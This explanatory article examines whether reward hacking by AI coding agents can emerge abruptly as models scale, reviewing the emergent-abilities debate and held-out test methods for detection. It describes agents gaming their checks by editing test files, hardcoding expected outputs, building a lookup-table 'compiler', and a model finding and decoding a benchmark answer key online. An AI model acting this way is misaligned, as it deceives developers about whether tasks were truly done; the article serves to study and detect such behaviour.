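# Emergent Abilities and Reward Hacking: Do New Exploits Arrive With Warning?

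## What is in dispute, and why does it matter for reward hacking?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI model scores well on the measure its designers use to train or judge it but fails to do what they wanted. An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that extrapolation from the smaller models would not have predicted. If the ability to cheat on a flawed measure can appear suddenly as models grow, tests on smaller models may give developers no warning of how larger ones will cheat.

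### A coding agent and its tests

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that engineers first set by training the program to predict text. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Engineers often train it further by reinforcement learning. They give the agent a task, such as fixing a bug, and it writes a patch (a change to the code). Automated tests then run, and the agent receives a reward if they pass. Training then adjusts the parameters to make whatever the agent did in its high-scoring attempts more likely.

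The engineers want working software, which is their true objective. Their proxy objective, the measurable stand-in for what they want, is passing the tests, which they can check easily and repeatedly. Training on a proxy is normal. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that user ratings similarly stand in for helpful conversation, and benchmark scores for competence.

An agent can pass the tests without ordinary debugging. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) sets up programming problems in which the agent can write the expected test answers straight into the program or edit the test files. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from the team behind the Qwen models, adds methods that depend on information left within the agent's reach, such as retrieving the original human fix from the project's records. Passing the tests therefore doesn't establish that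 ordinary debugging produced the patch.

A particular strategy of this sort is an exploit. One way to catch exploits is to keep some tests back. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents visible tests that each check one feature of a program, then scored the result on held-out tests that combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check selecting rows, joining tables and grouping results separately, while a held-out test makes one query do all three. Their measure of reward hacking is the difference in pass rates:

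$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

The held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should score about the same on both sets of tests. One agent in the study produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of memorised test inputs. But a program whose features work alone and fail in combination also shows a large gap between the two scores, which may reflect poor engineering rather than gaming.

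### Exploits that exist and exploits within reach

In theory, nearly every proxy has exploits. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that, unless a proxy ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, it is unhackable only if one of the two is constant, meaning that it gives every behaviour the same score. But the proof considers all possible behaviours, so an exploit may exist that a given system never finds.

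An exploit is reachable for a system if the system can find it and carry it out often enough for training, or the system's own choice of actions, to favour it. Frequency matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only if the agent tries it.

Exploits differ greatly in the skill they need. Editing a test file takes very little. Rogero recounts a much more demanding case from March 2026, in which the AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then looked for the answer key online and decoded it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. A model that fails at any of those steps cannot use the exploit, however badly its designers have specified the objective.

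Propensity, or how often a system uses an exploit that it is able to use, is separate from capability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports experiments in which training models to follow instructions appeared to strengthen their ability to predict what a flawed evaluator would accept, while safety behaviour partly suppressed the cheating itself. A low rate of hacking can therefore reflect a limit on what the system is able to do, or it can come from a system that is able to use the exploit but mostly doesn't.

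### The worry, and the gradualist reply

If a coding agent is too weak to find answer keys or to tamper with its tests unnoticed, it can pass only by fixing the bug. Its developers then see rewards and software quality rise together. This shows only that the test suite is a good objective for a system with few options, but the developers might reasonably conclude that it is a good objective in general.

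Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, puts this in general form. Let U be the objective the system pursues and V what people actually value, with V = 0 marking the outcome of never running the system. Let Π₁ be the narrow set of strategies open to the system while it is weak, and Π₂ the wider set open to it later. The trouble arises when

$$V(\text{best strategy for } U \text{ in } \Pi_1) > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad V(\text{best strategy for } U \text{ in } \Pi_2) < 0,$$

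with both values understood as expectations. U is the same throughout, and the system need not have become deceptive or unstable. It has a longer list to choose from, and the top of the longer list is bad. The entry's own illustration is an AI with the goal of producing smiles, which at first can do so only by being useful to people and later has drugs among its options.

*Context disaster* argues that removing known exploits may not help much, because an objective that needed patching in development will probably have further loopholes, and a much smarter system will search out the ones its designers missed. Experienced practitioners give similar advice in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which systems satisfied a task as defined but not as intended. It recommends distrusting newly designed objectives even after extensive experimentation. There is also some experimental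 support for abrupt change in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which reported that the behaviour of simulated agents shifted sharply as they became more capable, with "little prior warning".

Gradualists reply that proxy failures first appear in mild, visible forms, which developers can correct before they become dangerous. On this view, a flaw that would cause a disaster in a very capable system should cause a nuisance in a moderately capable one. For example, an agent will edit test files clumsily before it can steal an answer key skilfully, and engineers who catch the clumsy edits learn to guard the tests.

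OpenAI has made a version of this its policy. *How we think about safety and alignment*, its statement from early 2025, describes how the company stopped expecting one discontinuous leap and came to expect a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is gradual, the company reasons, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing systems step by step "aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the statement favours releasing models unless the evidence of immediate danger is incontrovertible (Fortune, 2025).

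Much of the disagreement is about whether mild and severe failures share a cause. Even if they do, a fix might remove that cause or only block the one route that developers noticed. Mild failures are also a useful warning only if enough time passes before the severe ones for someone to notice, understand and act. Sudden abilities would threaten this last condition most directly.

### Two camps on emergent abilities

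A model's scale is measured by its number of parameters or by the amount of computation or data used to train it. Its pre-training loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls with scale along a regular curve, and the fitted curve is called a scaling law. By fitting such a curve to the losses of several small models, a developer can forecast the loss of a much larger one fairly well. Researchers dispute whether particular abilities, such as arithmetic or finding an exploit, can be forecast too.

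People who take emergence at face value draw on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which models perform near chance up to some threshold of scale and well above chance beyond it. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models alone would have predicted that performance would stay near chance. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that strict scoring could make gradual improvement look like a jump, but thought this was at best an incomplete explanation. They also asked whether further scaling would bring abilities that no existing model showed, which is a concern for reward hacking because those abilities could include new exploits.

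Sceptics hold that the jumps come largely from the scoring. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that models improve steadily, but that an all-or-nothing metric, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, makes the improvement look sudden. A smooth metric, which gives partial credit or follows the probabilities the model assigns, shows gradual improvement. Using too few test questions exaggerates the jump, because a model that rarely succeeds then appears never to succeed. Schaeffer drew a reassuring conclusion about artificial general intelligence in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023): "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

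The dispute is not fully settled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), a textbook-style treatment, still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### Sharp, unpredictable or unnoticed

Part of the difficulty is that "sudden" can mean at least three things. A change is sharp if ability rises steeply with scale. It is unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen it from measurements on weaker systems. It is unnoticed if nobody was measuring the right thing while it happened. Schaeffer and colleagues treat sharpness and unpredictability as the two defining properties of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raises the third possibility, noting that nobody can predict capabilities they did not think to measure.

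Whether a change is abrupt is a separate question from whether it can be predicted. Water freezes abruptly, yet anyone with a thermometer can tell when it will happen. Similarly, a coding agent might go from almost never tampering with its tests to tampering in half its attempts between one model size and the next. If its developers had forecast the jump from smaller models, they would have new safeguards ready. Tampering could instead rise by only a percentage point or two with each new model, but developers who tracked only the share of tests passed would get no warning from that gradual rise.

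The gentle case is plausible. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models of very different ability all scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. A developer who saw only the visible scores could not have detected the difference.

Warning depends mostly on whether a change is predictable and whether anyone is measuring it. Steepness matters less, though a steep curve leaves less time between the first detectable cases of an exploit and the point when it is common. Much of the public argument has nevertheless been about steepness. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) presented the sceptics' finding as a matter of whether abilities jump or develop gradually. According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives went further and wrote that "rigorous statistical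 analysis" had debunked the original claim. Researchers have had a similar focus. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the field, remarks that the central dispute is entirely about benchmark curves.

OpenAI's statement relies heavily on the word "continuous", which invites the same confusion. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, a single-author piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, points out that forecasters normally use the word to mean that progress stays on the trend extrapolated from past data. Progress can be continuous in that sense and still be very fast, and being able to predict a change does not make it safe, since the prediction may be that things will go badly.

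CSET notes that the smooth metrics for the disputed abilities came after researchers had seen the jumps. That is a modest handicap for three-digit addition, because researchers know the correct sum and can give partial credit for a nearly correct one. It is a bigger problem for reward hacking when no one has thought of the exploit yet, because developers would have to guess what it looks like before they could measure a model's progress towards it.

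## Are sudden abilities created by the way success is scored?

Addition is the standard example of a sudden ability. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, in eight sizes and tested each on short sums. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80% right.

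Schaeffer and colleagues use a short piece of algebra and three sets of tests to argue that the scoring makes abilities appear sudden. Some parts of their argument are much stronger than others.

### The early reports

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic gave two more examples. DeepMind's language model Gopher took a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Google's program-writing models barely improved as their size grew about a hundredfold. Then the share of their programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% as the parameter count went from 68 billion to 138 billion.

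Overall loss fell smoothly throughout. Ganguli and colleagues thought this was compatible with sudden changes on a single task, because each task is a tiny part of what a language model predicts. Performance on one task can change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly, much as daily weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average. But they thought such changes made safety testing harder, because harmful abilities might also appear suddenly.

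Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases and plotted many of them against training computation, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). One of their benchmarks mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored near zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP, the amount used to train its 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA models scored near zero until about 10²³ FLOP.

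Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only at around 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning to follow instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and helped only at about 10²³ FLOP.

Experts also misread the flat part of a curve in at least one case. GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a later model of the same general design, scored above chance when scaled up to 540 billion parameters.

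The thresholds can change, as Wei and colleagues stressed. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not, possibly because its training data were better. Much smaller models can now add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple additions, with no special training in arithmetic. So a judgement that a model is too small for a task applies to a particular model family and training method, and it can become outdated without anyone building a larger model.

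The sceptics' case starts from a result that Wei and colleagues also reported. They measured cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. Exact-match scoring gives a wrong answer the same score whether the model had given the right one a probability of one in ten or one in a billion, while cross-entropy differs between these cases. On six tasks where the smaller LaMDA models performed near chance, their cross-entropy still improved with size, so the models were getting better in a way that the usual scores did not show.

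Wei and colleagues did not think this solved the puzzle. They could not use cross-entropy to predict the scale at which accuracy would jump. On tasks where models had to write an answer, cross-entropy also had an "elbow" at the point where accuracy jumped. On multiple-choice tasks, it improved for the correct and incorrect options alike, and the two separated only at about the scale where accuracy rose. Wei and colleagues attributed the shared improvement to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Whatever the cause, the models were not yet getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a developer who tracked cross-entropy only for the correct answers could have mistaken the early improvement for progress.

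### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long. Schaeffer and colleagues begin by assuming that the model's loss per token falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here c is a constant that sets the scale. Because α is negative, a larger N gives a smaller loss, and every tenfold increase in N cuts the loss by the same factor. The argument holds for any loss that falls smoothly as N grows.

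The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability, p, that the model gives to the correct token. Turning this round gives

$$p(N) = e^{-\text{loss}(N)} = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

An exact-match test requires all L tokens to be right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of this is p multiplied by itself L times:

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx p^{L} = \exp\!\left[-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

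The alternative is token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the model gets each token wrong with probability 1 − p, the expected number of changes is about

$$\text{edit distance}(N) \approx L(1-p)$$

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, since a mistake early in an answer often causes more mistakes later. They use it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. For an answer of five tokens, the formulas give:

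| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Accuracy (p⁵) | Expected edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points of accuracy, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Edit distance falls by one token each time. When the chance is 0.2, accuracy is 0.03%, which is indistinguishable from zero on an ordinary graph.

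Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the sudden appearance of an ability to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

The formulas also show what a smooth metric can offer someone who wants a warning. In the expression for accuracy, L only multiplies the loss. On a graph with model size on a logarithmic axis, this slides the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. The chance of getting a single token right therefore rises just as steeply as the chance of getting all five right, but it does so in smaller models. The gap between the two curves is a factor of

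$$L^{1/|\alpha|}$$

in model size. On this model, then, scoring by token gives earlier notice of the same rise, and how much earlier depends on the length of the answer and on how fast the loss is falling. Brando Miranda, speaking for Schaeffer and colleagues in a 2024 interview, made a related point: even for answers one token long, accuracy is an exponential function of the loss, so jumps should already occur there.

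The GPT-3 addition scores allow a rough check. According to the formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy should itself follow a power law. It is 2.53 for the 13-billion-parameter model (8% accuracy) and 0.22 for the 175-billion-parameter model (80%). A power law through those two points has an exponent of about −0.93. Extended down to 6 billion parameters, it predicts an accuracy of 0.55%, which agrees with the reported "less than 1%". This is weak evidence, because a curve with two free constants can always fit two points, and many curves would predict less than 1%. Still, the most famous jump in this literature is compatible with a loss on addition that followed a single power law throughout. With that exponent, if a model reaches a given accuracy on five-token answers, a model about 5.6 times smaller would reach the same success rate per token.

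### Resolution

The sceptics attribute part of the effect to the number of questions on a test. A test with n questions has a resolution of 1/n, so it cannot measure a nonzero success rate below that. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. After one toss, the estimated chance of heads can only be 0 or 1. After two tosses it can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and after F tosses it can only be a multiple of 1/F.

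If a model's true success rate is q, the chance that it gets nothing right on n questions is

$$(1-q)^{n}$$

All-or-nothing scoring makes this problem much worse, because p^L can be tiny even when p is fairly large. A model with p = 0.5 gives a perfect five-token answer once in 32 attempts and a perfect twenty-token answer about once in a million. Scoring each token separately gives n × L observations from n answers, and about half of them will be correct. A few dozen answers are then enough to detect a skill that might take millions of questions to find with exact-match scoring.

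How much low resolution contributes to the published jumps depends on the test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used 2,000 random problems for each arithmetic task, so each answer changed the score by 0.05 percentage points. A success rate of 0.55% would have produced about 11 correct answers. Low resolution therefore can't be the main reason that the three-digit addition curve looks flat just before it rises. Some other tests were far shorter, such as the logical arguments task, one of six for which Wei and colleagues examined cross-entropy, which had 32 questions. A model with a true success rate of 0.55% would score zero on it about five times out of six.

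The same arithmetic applies to looking for exploits. A developer who reads 200 of a coding agent's attempts and finds no tampering can rule out, with 95% confidence, only tampering rates above about 1.5%. An agent that tampers in 1% of a million training attempts will do so ten thousand times, which gives reinforcement learning many opportunities to reinforce the behavior.

Schaeffer and colleagues add that developers build few very large models, so the upper part of a curve may be based on one or two points. The models they could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, and the data don't show how performance changes between them.

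### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

For their main test, Schaeffer and colleagues gave those four models two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on four- or five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily with size. Because the outputs were the same, the difference in the curves could only have come from the scoring.

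They also generated more test questions and scored the answers by exact match again. All four models, including the smallest, performed above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

In their survey, Berti and colleagues find the edit-distance curves less regular than Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, and object that the claimed match between model and data comes without error bounds or a statistical test. This criticism is fair, because with only four language models, one of them far larger than the rest, it is hard to distinguish a smooth curve from one with a bend.

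The survey also objects to the logarithmic vertical axis that Schaeffer and colleagues used for the retest with more questions. On such an axis, the steps from 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and 10% to 100% all look the same size. Accuracy on the longer answers still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model, and the survey questions why that doesn't count as a jump. It is a jump in the sense that the change is just as steep as before. But a logarithmic axis is the right choice for checking whether the small models' accuracy was really zero, and it wasn't. The retest therefore counts against the idea that small models lacked the ability, but it doesn't show that the ability rises less steeply.

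Critics of Wei have complained that a logarithmic horizontal axis makes gradual growth look abrupt. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied by replotting the arithmetic results on a linear axis, where the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. He also defended the logarithmic axis on the grounds that developers scale models by multiplication. The PaLM models, for example, went from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters.

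Edit distance may not even measure arithmetic ability. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is one edit away from the correct answer but wrong by 7,000. The metric can also overstate an error. The numbers 9999 and 10000 differ by one, but turning the first into the second takes five edits.

The sceptics' argument only needs edit distance to track how often the model gets each token right, which it does reasonably well, even though it is a poor measure of mathematical competence. Digits may also be a natural unit here. *Modular Arithmetic* found that several recent models handle sums digit by digit, with distinct internal pathways for different digit positions, even when their vocabulary includes tokens that stand for several digits. It is unknown whether GPT-3 worked the same way.

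### Counting jumps across BIG-Bench

Arithmetic is only one ability. To see whether scoring explained the others, Schaeffer and colleagues turned to BIG-Bench, a set of 204 tasks that Quanta Magazine says 450 researchers put together. Its creators had noticed that performance on most tasks improved smoothly with scale, while on others it stayed near zero and then leapt. They measured the leaps with a score called breakthroughness, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out along with a companion score for steady improvement, called linearity:

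$$B = \frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}} \qquad\quad \text{Lin} = \frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\text{mean of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

The values y₁, y₂, … are the scores of successively larger models. I(y) is the gap between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst. One large step among small ones raises the mean of the squared steps a lot but barely changes the median, so it gives high breakthroughness and low linearity.

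For example, four models might score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps between them are 5, 10 and 70 points, and the gap between the lowest and highest scores is 85 points. Breakthroughness is 85 ÷ 10 = 8.5, and linearity is about 2.1. If the scores had risen from 5% to 90% in equal steps, both numbers would be 3.

Schaeffer and colleagues applied the breakthroughness formula, which they called the "emergence score", to the published BIG-Bench results. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. In a list of emergent tasks that Wei had labelled by hand, the cases occurred under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and over 92% of them occurred under either exact string match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise.

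Berti and colleagues think the threshold for emergence was too strict. By their account, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if it scored above 100, meaning that the overall gap was more than 100 times the median step. The four models in the survey's example above, which jump from 20% to 90%, score 8.5 and would not count. Berti and colleagues suggest that a score of 20 or more might reasonably qualify, though this would still exclude their example.

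A high cut-off also tends to select cases in which poor resolution may have created the flat stretch, and to miss leaps that start from a gentle slope. The score becomes very large when the small models' results barely differ, and if most of them score exactly zero, the formula divides by zero. A test with too few questions produces this pattern.

None of this affects the 92% figure, because it rests on Wei's hand labels and not on the cut-off. Its value as evidence depends on how widely BIG-Bench uses the two metrics. If most tasks rely on them, most emergent cases would fall under them regardless of what causes emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that many BIG-Bench tasks have several metrics, and that the jumps don't appear under the others. This is better evidence because it compares scores within the same task.

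They made this comparison directly for LaMDA, whose outputs were public. They took tasks on which its score jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct option. If that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. Berti and colleagues note that this test covered three tasks, one of which had not shown a jump under the original metric.

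Two or three tasks are a small sample, and arithmetic is not typical of emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by topic and found that a relatively low share of the arithmetic and mathematical ones were emergent. The highest shares were in analogical reasoning, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. The p^L formula suits tasks where a model has to write an answer several tokens long. For multiple-choice questions, the sceptics have to rely on the step in the grading, and they have much less evidence for that explanation.

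Some cases could also be due to chance. By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with around 40 metrics and 10 model families, or about 88,000 combinations. Anyone who searches that many noisy curves for sudden jumps will find a few.

### Producing jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to produce abrupt jumps in vision models by scoring them harshly. They knew of no reports of such jumps in these models, which developers usually score with smooth metrics. If harsh scoring creates jumps, it should create them in vision models too.

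Schaeffer and colleagues tested small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of test images whose error was below a fixed cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, the networks appeared to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images. In another experiment, networks that recognised handwritten characters improved gradually when scored one character at a time, but abruptly when they had to get every character in a group right. Networks that recognised handwritten digits showed the same pattern.

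Miranda described this in his interview as an interventional experiment, because they changed one thing and watched the effect. It shows that the choice of metric alone can produce a convincing jump in models that are improving smoothly, but it can't show that this happened in any particular language model, because a metric with a cut-off would also produce a jump if the underlying ability had suddenly improved.

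### Is exact success what matters?

Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under a different metric but doubts that this makes them unimportant. If a user asks a chatbot for 15 + 23, the answer has to be 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to test whether the model can add, and any scheme for awarding the credit would be arbitrary.

Miranda disagreed about arithmetic, because teachers give partial credit to a pupil who forgets to carry a one and don't conclude that the pupil can't do mathematics. But Wei's point is stronger for tasks where near misses have no value. If a coding agent's reward depends on passing its tests, an attempt to tamper with them that almost works gets no reward and has the same effect on training as any other failure.

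The sceptics don't need to deny this. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets their claim as conditional. If an ability is called emergent because it is unpredictable, and changing the metric makes it predictable, then the reason for calling it emergent no longer holds. The sceptics have not said that people should stop using all-or-nothing metrics or that smooth ones are better in general. Wei and the sceptics can therefore agree that exact success is what matters, and that a different metric might be the one to monitor.

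They disagree about whether tracking a smooth substitute measure helps. Wei wrote that such a measure would be very significant if it allowed someone to predict exact success, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one that did. In his experience, developers could forecast GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, while other behaviours were unpredictable even from models trained with half of it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly argued in Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". Researchers have since tried to make such forecasts, with mixed results.

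Windows on Theory raises a problem that more data would not fix. Many real tasks require every step in a series to succeed, and people often don't know how to break such a task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. A multi-step exploit that nobody has thought of yet is such a task.

### Partial-credit scores that jump anyway

Harsh scoring doesn't seem to explain every jump, because some remain when answers get partial credit. Wei and colleagues used all the metrics that BIG-Bench provides for three tasks that require written answers, including BLEU and ROUGE, which reward an answer for sharing words and phrases with the correct one. Performance still rose sharply at the same threshold.

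Schaeffer and colleagues answer some of this well by pointing out that a metric can give partial credit and still be harsh. BLEU counts matching runs of one, two, three and four words and takes a geometric mean, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. A model that writes "hello there general" when that is exactly the correct answer scores zero, because three words contain no run of four. In simulations, a version of ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%.

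This reply doesn't apply to cross-entropy, which is about as smooth as a metric can be. In one of Wei's examples, a task that involves converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the cross-entropy of the LaMDA models has a large kink at the point where the other scores start to rise sharply. The p^L formula can't explain the kink, because it assumes that the loss falls smoothly. If the loss itself bends, a jump in accuracy only reflects that bend. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he still saw discontinuities in the literature under continuous metrics and in single-step tasks, and later studies have reported more of them.

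Curves that fall before they rise are also hard for the sceptics to explain. Wei points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then improves sharply. If p rises with scale, p^L rises too, so the sceptics' formula cannot turn steady improvement into a decline. Something other than the scoring must cause the fall, and perhaps the recovery too.

Wei also cites chain-of-thought prompting, which makes small models worse and large ones much better. This is less of a problem for the sceptics. Suppose a problem takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes all ten about 11% of the time, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes them about 82% of the time. If the weaker model succeeds 20% of the time when answering directly and the stronger one 40%, writing out the steps hurts the weaker model and greatly helps the stronger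 one. Both abilities could still have improved smoothly in between, with the threshold falling where the success rate for writing out the steps overtakes the rate for answering directly. The percentages are invented, so the example shows only that a gradual explanation is possible.

### What the paper does not claim

Schaeffer and colleagues were more careful than much of the coverage of their work. They argue that some abilities previously reported as emergent appear to be products of how researchers analysed them, and they state explicitly that they are not claiming large language models cannot display emergent abilities. They could not test several of the models behind those reports, including Gopher and PaLM, because the companies that owned them had not made them available.

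Stanford HAI's article said that artificial general intelligence would be foreseeable, which goes well beyond the evidence. The experiments covered two kinds of arithmetic on four GPT-3 models, a handful of LaMDA tasks, a reanalysis of published benchmark scores and some small vision networks. They support caution in reading benchmark graphs, but don't show that new abilities can generally be predicted.

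Schaeffer and colleagues also allow that some jumps may be real. They discuss a proposal by Caballero and others that performance follows a power law with breaks in it, so that the rate of improvement changes abruptly at certain scales. They say this and their own explanation could both be true, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to. They also mention a proposal by Michaud and colleagues, which they find very interesting, that a network learns many small separate skills and can do a task once it has learned all the skills the task needs. One way to tell a real jump from an apparent one on a given task is to measure the loss on that task across enough model sizes to reveal any bend.

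## Do any jumps remain under smooth scoring?

If harsh scoring creates the jumps, they should vanish when someone rescores the same models on the same tasks with a smooth metric. Several teams have tried this, mostly on multiple-choice exams and memorised facts, and some sudden changes remain. These changes differ in kind, and some come with more warning than others.

### A threshold in pre-training loss

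In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on twelve benchmarks, and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size.

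The points for all three models fell on the same curves. On eight benchmarks, including reading comprehension and common-sense inference, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its score began to climb. Those four were the multiple-choice exams MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese), and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, in both languages. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on the same four.

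A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size, but only for a fixed amount of training text. Loss then depends on the number of parameters N as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability needs a loss below η, the model needs at least

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters. More text lowers the loss at any given size, so a smaller model can then cross the same threshold. This would help to explain why published size thresholds keep moving.

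For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two smooth metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, and then rose. The Brier score started improving earlier, but this is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On a four-option exam, with squared errors summed over the options, a model that guesses by always putting all its probability on option A has an average error of 1.5, while one that guesses by giving each option 25% has an error of 0.75. Only an error below 0.75 shows any knowledge, and the models achieved that only after crossing the threshold.

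Du and colleagues make the same objection to the sceptics' rescoring of Google's LaMDA models. They calculated the score for random guessing on each task and concluded that only the largest model did better. If so, the smooth curves mostly show smaller models becoming less overconfident in their guesses. Their conclusion rests on a guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, but it is still a serious problem for the multiple-choice evidence, which was already thin.

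Du and colleagues tried smooth metrics only on the two exams. They scored GSM8K by exact match, so the sceptics' p^L formula could still account for its flat stretch. The curves also bend at the threshold and then climb gradually rather than leaping to a high score. A developer who tests often would catch the early part of the climb, but would get no warning of it from the flat part. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer, so developers of other models can't reuse it.

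### One training run per size

Scaling curves usually rest on a single training run at each model size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a team at Harvard trained hundreds of small models of each size that differed only in the seed, which sets the random starting point of a run. For an addition task, the team trained 200 models of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For a task that involved counting from one number to another, they trained 250 models of each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60.

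At many model sizes, most runs either failed the longer problems or mostly solved them, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly as the models got larger.

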